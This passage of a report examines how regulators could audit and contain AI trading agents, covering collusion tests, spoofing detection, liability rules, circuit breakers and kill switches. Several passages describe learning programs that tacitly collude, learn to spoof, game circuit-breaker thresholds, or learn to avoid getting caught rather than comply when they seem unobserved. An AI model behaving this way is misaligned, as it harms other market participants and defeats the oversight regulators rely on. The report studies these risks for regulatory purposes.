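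The exclusion may be temporary. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), one of the other agencies announced a formal request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The Financial Express reported in June that regulators were questioning banks about AI but had not yet told them what to do.

### When every firm passes its own audit

Suppose 20 firms use programs that sell when prices fall, and each program adds 0.06 to the market's loop gain. A firm that tests its program alone finds that an initial fall of 1% grows to about 1.06%, which seems harmless. With all 20 running, the gain is 1.2, so each round of selling causes a larger fall than the last. Each firm's audit was correct but left out the other 19 programs.

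Blame is difficult to assign even after the crash. If any one firm had been absent, the gain would have been 1.14 and the fall would still have run away, so each firm can truthfully argue that the crash would have happened without it. The gain would have dropped below 1 only if at least four firms had been absent. To establish this, an investigator would have to run the firms' programs together, leaving some of them out.

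Order records alone can't replace that experiment, because they can show that the 20 firms sold in the same minute but not whether the firms reacted to one another's sales or to the same news. Existing guidance doesn't solve this problem either. The Federal Reserve recommends looking at the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, but only for models within one bank.

### Looking for collusion without messages

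Investigators of human cartels look for emails, phone calls and meetings. The speculators in Dou and colleagues' simulations never communicated, so a search for messages would find nothing, whether or not they colluded.

Investigators with access to the programs could repeat Dou and colleagues' test by hiding past prices from the programs and checking whether the extra profit disappears. Without access, they have to infer collusion from the programs' behaviour.

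*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test for sellers' pricing algorithms, using data the algorithms collect themselves. The test is based on regret, the extra profit a seller could have earned by systematically choosing differently. In the earlier example of two informed traders, each cartel member could have earned $225 more by departing from the cartel's strategy. A trader who repeatedly passes up such gains has high regret, while competing traders have none.

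Such a test might catch both trading programs that punish each other and those that merely trade cautiously, and it wouldn't require evidence of intent. But the auditor would need to know how much information each trader had about the asset's value, which order records don't contain.

The test may fail an honest algorithm (a false positive) or pass one that keeps prices too high (a false negative). According to *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020), older methods that assumed perfectly rational behaviour produced too many false positives. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) describes a version of the regret test that fails fewer honest algorithms. But it can also pass some algorithms that keep prices too high, because they behave like sellers with high costs.

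### Collusion that no single record reveals

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of collusion that cannot be detected from any one firm's bids. Suppose two bidders in an auction each bid between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and the winner pays its own bid. If they bid independently, the seller receives $66.67 on average. If they always bid the same amount, the seller averages only $50, even though each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases.

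Bidders could collude without exchanging messages by calculating their bids from the same public data with the same formula, or by using the same AI model. Xu and colleagues proved that, in that case, a test of one bidder's history flags colluders exactly as often as honest bidders. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would catch 5% of colluders, however much data it uses.

Comparing two bidders' histories works much better, and in simulations it detected the collusion practically every time. Real bidders are harder to judge, because honest bidders' bids are often correlated too. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. To keep false positives at 5%, a test could flag only pairs with a correlation above a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how the data were cleaned. Collecting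 more data would not lower this threshold, because the correlation between honest bidders is not sampling noise. Five colluding bidders could stay at the threshold and still take between 4.6% and 10.6% of the seller's revenue.

The researchers also had 20 language models bid in simulated auctions, each under three different sets of instructions. After controlling for the information an auditor could see, bids from two agents using the same model had a correlation of 0.053, while bids from agents using different models had almost none. The link from sharing a model was too weak for the Ethereum test to detect and would probably cost the seller little, though the loss might be greater in a market with many such agents.

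Learned spoofing leaves clearer traces because the false orders are in the records. In simulation, Byrd's detector easily distinguished the spoofing program from the honest rule. Spoofing is rare in real markets, so even a good detector could raise mostly false alarms. If 100 out of a million sequences of orders are spoofing, a detector that catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 90 correct ones. Investigators could use it to choose which traders to examine, but not as proof.

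Xu and colleagues suggest that, when collusion involves no messages, regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to identify conspirators. In the Ethereum auctions, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. Counting operators instead of identities made a standard measure of concentration about 3.5 times as high.

A similar count would be useful for AI traders and advisers, but today's audit trails lack the information it would require. The European marks identify a firm's algorithm by the firm's own code, so they don't show when two firms have built their algorithms on the same language model. If firms had to report the model and version behind each order, including orders that a person placed on AI advice, regulators could at least count the independent opinions in a market.

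Most trades on regulated exchanges can be audited, and a single model can be audited at least partly if its owner has kept the right records. Outcomes that many firms' models produce together are the hardest to audit, mainly because nobody has all the programs and inputs in one place. New reporting rules could partly change that.

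## Who is answerable and what can stop a loop

Suppose investigators establish that a learning program's false orders cost other traders $15 million. The program cannot repay them, and the threat of prison cannot deter it, so the law has to hold a company or a person answerable. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee demanded clear rules on liability for cases in which an autonomous model leads to fraud or errors, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*. But liability applies only after the damage is done, so markets also need ways to stop a feedback loop while it is running.

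### Liability when nobody meant harm

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its program causes, however careful the firm was. Nobody has to prove intent, and the firm has a reason to look for dangers that outsiders can't see. But the rule deters a firm only if it expects to get caught. If the program in the example earned its owner $10 million and regulators catch one such program in five, paying for the harm costs an owner $3 million on average, so the program is still profitable. The payment would have to exceed $50 million to make the program unprofitable on average.

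Strict liability also needs a narrow definition of harm, because a firm could hardly trade if it had to compensate everyone hurt by its price impact. Judging conduct by its effect provides such a definition, as with the false signals and artificial prices in EU market abuse law. The two approaches work well together, since strict liability can determine who pays for conduct that the effect test forbids.

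Regulators can also punish a firm for supervising its programs badly. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital started using new software that a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. Old code on that server began sending orders continuously. In 45 minutes Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls and did not have to show that anyone meant harm.

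The SEC's general power to punish poor supervision is narrower, because it applies only when someone the firm supervised broke the law. If a program spoofs and no human intended it, there may be no such person. The CFTC's supervision rule for futures firms can apply even if no one broke the law.

When a firm breaks a rule, British regulators can also act against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business, if they can prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This puts the manager's own career at risk, whereas shareholders bear the cost of a fine on the firm. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Financial Policy Committee, argued that managers who choose a complex model over a simple one are responsible if it behaves differently from the simplified explanation they had of it. Such a rule may lead managers to turn down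 useful programs or spend their time on paperwork to prove they were careful.

These rules would have different consequences for the three cases discussed earlier:

| Basis for liability | Sarao's fake orders | Jane Street's disputed trades | A program that learned to spoof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | He pays for the harm | The firm pays for any harm, even if it was engaged in honest arbitrage | The firm pays, even if it tested the program carefully |
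| Failure to supervise | Adds little, since he traded for himself | Adds little if managers approved the strategy | The firm answers if its tests or limits were poor |
| Senior managers | Adds little, for the same reason | A manager answers if the trades broke a rule and the manager did too little to prevent it | A manager answers for skipping reasonable precautions |
| Effect on the market | Manipulation | Manipulation if the price was artificial and the firm had no legitimate reason | Manipulation by the firm |

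Only strict liability would avoid the dispute over why Jane Street traded, because it would disregard the firm's reasons, which may have been legitimate. The choice of rule matters most for trading programs that learn, because American law on intent mostly doesn't cover them. A duty to supervise is probably the easiest way to close that gap, since a reasonable firm would now test whether its program had learned to spoof.

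None of these rules covers the 20 firms from the last section, whose programs together caused a crash that no single firm could have prevented, because every order was genuine and each firm may have supervised its program well. Preventing such a crash requires a way to slow or halt trading across the whole market.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically after a large price move. In the US, the breaker for the whole stock market compares the S&P 500 with its closing level on the previous day:

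| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the two lower thresholds can stop trading only once a day.

US exchanges introduced a separate brake for single shares after the flash crash of 2010. For a large company whose shares cost more than $3, it works like this:

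1. A computer calculates the share's average price over the last five minutes, say $100.
2. It sets a band of 5% on either side, and the exchanges refuse any trade below $95 or above $105.
3. If the lowest asking price falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.
4. The exchange where the share is listed collects orders and reopens trading with an auction.

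The band is 10% for most smaller companies and wider for very cheap shares. It would have prevented the trades in Accenture at one cent. But it stops sudden falls much better than steady ones, because it follows the price down. A share that falls by 1% a minute is only about 3% below its five-minute average, so it could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a trading pause.

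EU law requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a sharp move, but lets each exchange set the thresholds. Britain takes a similar approach.

### Limits and emergency stops inside firms

A bad order is easier to stop inside the firm, before it reaches the exchange. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes. The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send. It also requires a program that has repeated a strategy a set number of times to switch off until a designated employee turns it back on.

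Such limits work only if they are set properly. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell shares worth $58 million but mistakenly entered a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let $189 billion through to an algorithm that would sell the shares over the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices across Europe dropped sharply for a few minutes. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million in 2024. A hard limit of $1 billion on any one basket would have blocked the mistaken order and still allowed the intended sale.

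EU firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every exchange. Their monitoring systems must raise an alarm within five seconds of a problem. In the US, the CFTC proposed a similar duty for automated futures traders in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020.

Knight Capital shows why firms need to prepare such a stop in advance. Its staff did not know which software was at fault, so they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That activated the old code on those servers too, and they sent even more orders.

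A kill function cancels a firm's orders but leaves it with the positions it has already taken. If the firm is a market maker, cancelling its orders also reduces liquidity for everyone else. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, warns that firms cannot simply turn off AI systems on which other systems depend, and that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. If several large market makers used their kill functions in the same minute, each could be acting responsibly and the order book could still become as empty as it was in the flash crash.

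### Whether halts calm markets

A halt stops the rounds of a feedback loop for a few minutes, but its lasting effect depends on what happens to the loop gain. Suppose bad news lowers share prices by 4%, and r is 0.75. The next round takes off another 3%, which brings the total to 7% and triggers a halt. The final fall depends on r after trading resumes:

| Loop gain after the halt | Final fall |
| --- | --- |
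| 0.25, because buyers have had time to arrive | 8% |
| 0.75, as before | 16% |
| 0.9, because sellers fear another halt | 34% |

The last row relates to what economists call the magnet effect. An investor who needs cash today and sees the market down 6% has a reason to sell before a 7% fall halts trading. If many investors do this, their selling causes the halt. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues showed in a model that rational investors behave this way. The breaker raised volatility as prices approached the threshold and made them more likely to reach it.

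China seems to provide a real example. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a main share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The index reached both thresholds on the first day of trading under the rule. Three days later it did so again, and the market traded for less than 15 minutes that day. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. Because the thresholds were so close together, anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the market closed for the day. Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, including worries about the currency, so the rule was probably only part of the cause.

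The American breaker has a better record. It halted trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, each time after a 7% fall. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days and never reached the 13% threshold. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and found no significant magnet effect. The group included the exchanges that run the breaker, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without it. The wide gap between the 7% and 13% thresholds may well have helped.

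For single shares, the evidence on trading pauses is mixed. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied pauses on Nasdaq in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019). The pauses tended to break price trends and helped investors find an accurate price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices were higher afterwards. So pauses may help to end a feedback loop even though trading is rougher once it resumes.

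Trading halts can also cause prices in related markets to diverge. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Arbitrageurs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its shares. The pauses prevented them from doing this reliably, and some funds traded far below the value of their shares.

None of these studies involved AI traders. A learning program could adapt to a circuit breaker more precisely than people do, since the thresholds are public and the program can be trained in a simulator. If selling just before a halt is profitable, the program will probably learn to do it. But a halt also gives people several minutes to inspect a faulty program, which is far more useful when the program would otherwise have made thousands of trades in that time.

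### What officials propose for AI

Most official proposals concern the behaviour of individual firms. Hall's 2024 speech, which gave Hall's own views and not the Bank of England's, was a thought experiment about two future trading programs. One, "Val", estimates what an asset is worth and trades when the price differs from that estimate. If Val did better than people, investors would move their money to similar programs. Prices would become more accurate, but many firms would end up with the same positions and too much borrowed money. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel laureates, which nearly collapsed in 1998 and needed a rescue coordinated by the Federal Reserve.

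Hall proposed giving Val extensive training and testing, strict loss limits, human oversight and a kill switch. Hall also described a safer arrangement, apparently common at the time, in which AI searches for trading signals and a simpler, more predictable program places the orders.

The other program, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do. It might learn to profit from making a shock worse, as in the scenario the Financial Policy Committee described a year later. Hall suggested training Flo to follow the regulators' rule book, much as Anthropic trains language models to follow a written constitution. Regulators or exchanges could make such training compulsory.

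Hall pointed out two weaknesses in this remedy. Later training can overwrite what a program learned about the rules, so a firm would have to keep reinforcing them. A program may also learn to avoid getting caught rather than to comply. A firm could check for this by testing the program in a simulated market where breaking a rule is profitable and nobody seems to be watching.

Hall said in 2024 that these risks came from possible future programs, not from anything in the market at the time. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). If the Bank became concerned, it would normally talk to the firms involved first and then to regulators. In a November 2026 speech, "Principals and Agents", Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify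 volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

The Treasury Committee said in a January 2026 report that the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank of England and the FCA exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not believe the financial sector was prepared for a major AI incident. The committee wanted stress tests, and it wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 what it expects of senior managers whose firms use AI.

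The Bank replied in April that it was already running the simulations and scenario analysis described earlier. This was a fair answer to the charge of doing nothing, but a weaker one to the complaint about public protection, because research does not oblige any firm to change. Since then, the FCA has published its first examples of good and poor practice. Legal 500 reports that the FCA also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses would be especially valuable because regulators could learn from a faulty agent that somebody stopped in time.

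The main international text comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities around the world. In August, its chair, Bailey (2026), warned in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* of a possible disorderly fall in markets and of risks from the most advanced AI.

The FSB's June draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offers firms a "menu" of 12 practices. Four cover the organisation as a whole, including the role of its board of directors. The other eight cover individual uses of AI, from the choice of model to human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers. The draft is explicitly not an international standard, and FSB decisions are not legally binding.

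The final version, published on 15 October, is stricter about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should define in advance when an agent must ask for human approval, depending on the risk. The FSB also deleted its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the report as saying that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or instructions. This suggests that approval for an agent should lapse when a firm connects it to something new.

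### Stops that officials are only studying

In a June 2026 speech in Sintra, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden said that research with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. These would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The research could also examine whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. The speech proposed no specific rules, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026).

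Existing circuit breakers already halt trading for everyone when prices fall far enough. A new mechanism would add the most if it could stop only the agents running on a faulty model while other traders continued to buy and sell. An exchange could then remove the sellers driving the loop and keep the bargain hunters. But it would have to know which model was behind each order, and today's records do not include that. Stopping all the agents running on one popular model could also remove many buyers at once.

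In slides that the Kansas City Fed published, the economist Markus Brunnermeier raised the possibility of dividing markets into segments, perhaps together with circuit breakers. A problem in one segment would then spread less easily to the rest, but each segment would have less liquidity.

Breeden also considered it unrealistic to have a human approve every action of every agent. This is compatible with the FSB's guidance if firms choose their triggers well. An agent that places 10,000 orders a day cannot wait for approval of each one, but a firm can require approval before the agent doubles its position or starts trading a new kind of contract. However, a feedback loop may consist entirely of small, routine orders that don't trigger a review.

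### Where the AI Act and supplier rules apply

The EU's AI Act mostly does not cover trading. Trading systems are not on its list of high-risk uses and remain subject to the rules on algorithmic trading and market abuse. The list does include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness and systems that price life or health insurance. It therefore covers models that score individual borrowers but not those that score companies, even though both can create the self-fulfilling loop in lending.

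The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

Two other parts of the Act could affect markets indirectly. It bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, which might cover an extreme version of the trading app that learns to frighten its customers. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. This requirement applies to the model inside an LLM trading agent, but not to what a particular fund tells the agent to do.

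Financial supervisors have more direct power over shared suppliers, at least in Europe. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they can designate a technology company as critical to the financial sector and inspect it. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. AI models therefore came under this supervision mainly when firms used them through a designated cloud company. Even then, supervisors were concerned with whether the service was reliable, not whether its users all traded alike.

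Britain has a similar system for "critical third parties", but the Treasury had not designated any when the Treasury Committee reported in January 2026. In October, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) called a deeper understanding of AI's risks critical to safe adoption. It also asked the FPC to monitor the system and the danger of relying on the same suppliers, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026).

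Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank said in late November that recent failures at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed why firms should not depend on a single provider. At the same time, Bailey called for countries, especially China, to cooperate on testing new AI models before and after release.

US bank regulators can examine companies that provide services to banks. A hedge fund's AI supplier is outside that power.

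### Objections to stronger rules

Some regulators think existing law is enough, at least for now. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI and wanted to make full use of the ones it had. The Knight and Citigroup cases support this view, because regulators punished both firms even though nobody had meant to cause harm. A rule that names no technology also still applies when the technology changes.

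But Rathi acknowledged a gap in the rules on advice. AI tools that give general information, not personal recommendations, are outside financial regulation, even if millions of savers act on that information. Breeden likewise said that current frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Existing law deals better with an identifiable mistake by one firm than with a crash caused by many firms' lawful trades.

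Halts have a more immediate drawback, because they trap people who need to sell and can move the loop to other markets. A fund that must repay its lender today may sell something else instead, such as government bonds, and spread the selling to a market that was calm. Selling can also move to cryptocurrency exchanges, many of which trade around the clock without any market-wide circuit breaker.

Requiring firms to use different AI models could make each firm's decisions worse but the market price more accurate. The traders in the earlier example each typically err by $100, and the error in their average estimate is about $50 because their errors have a correlation of 0.25. If a rule makes them use a wider range of weaker models, each might err by $120, but with a correlation of only 0.10, the error in their average estimate would fall to about $38. No firm would choose a weaker model by itself,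 because it would bear the whole cost and receive only a tiny part of the benefit.

That supports a rule only if more variety lowers the correlation, and in Kohli's simulation adding providers did almost nothing to limit market-wide selling. Giving accounts different risk settings worked much better and did not require anyone to use a worse model. Regulators who want variety should therefore probably start with the rules that determine when programs sell.

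Strict rules may also favour large firms. If testing an AI trading system costs $2 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $20 million and 0.1% for one that earns $2 billion. Small firms might give up their own models and rent one from a dominant supplier, which would make the market less varied. The FSB's draft is meant to avoid this by letting smaller and simpler firms adopt only the practices relevant to them. But a firm's size is a poor measure of the danger of herding, because a thousand small funds that trade alike might each qualify for the lighter treatment.
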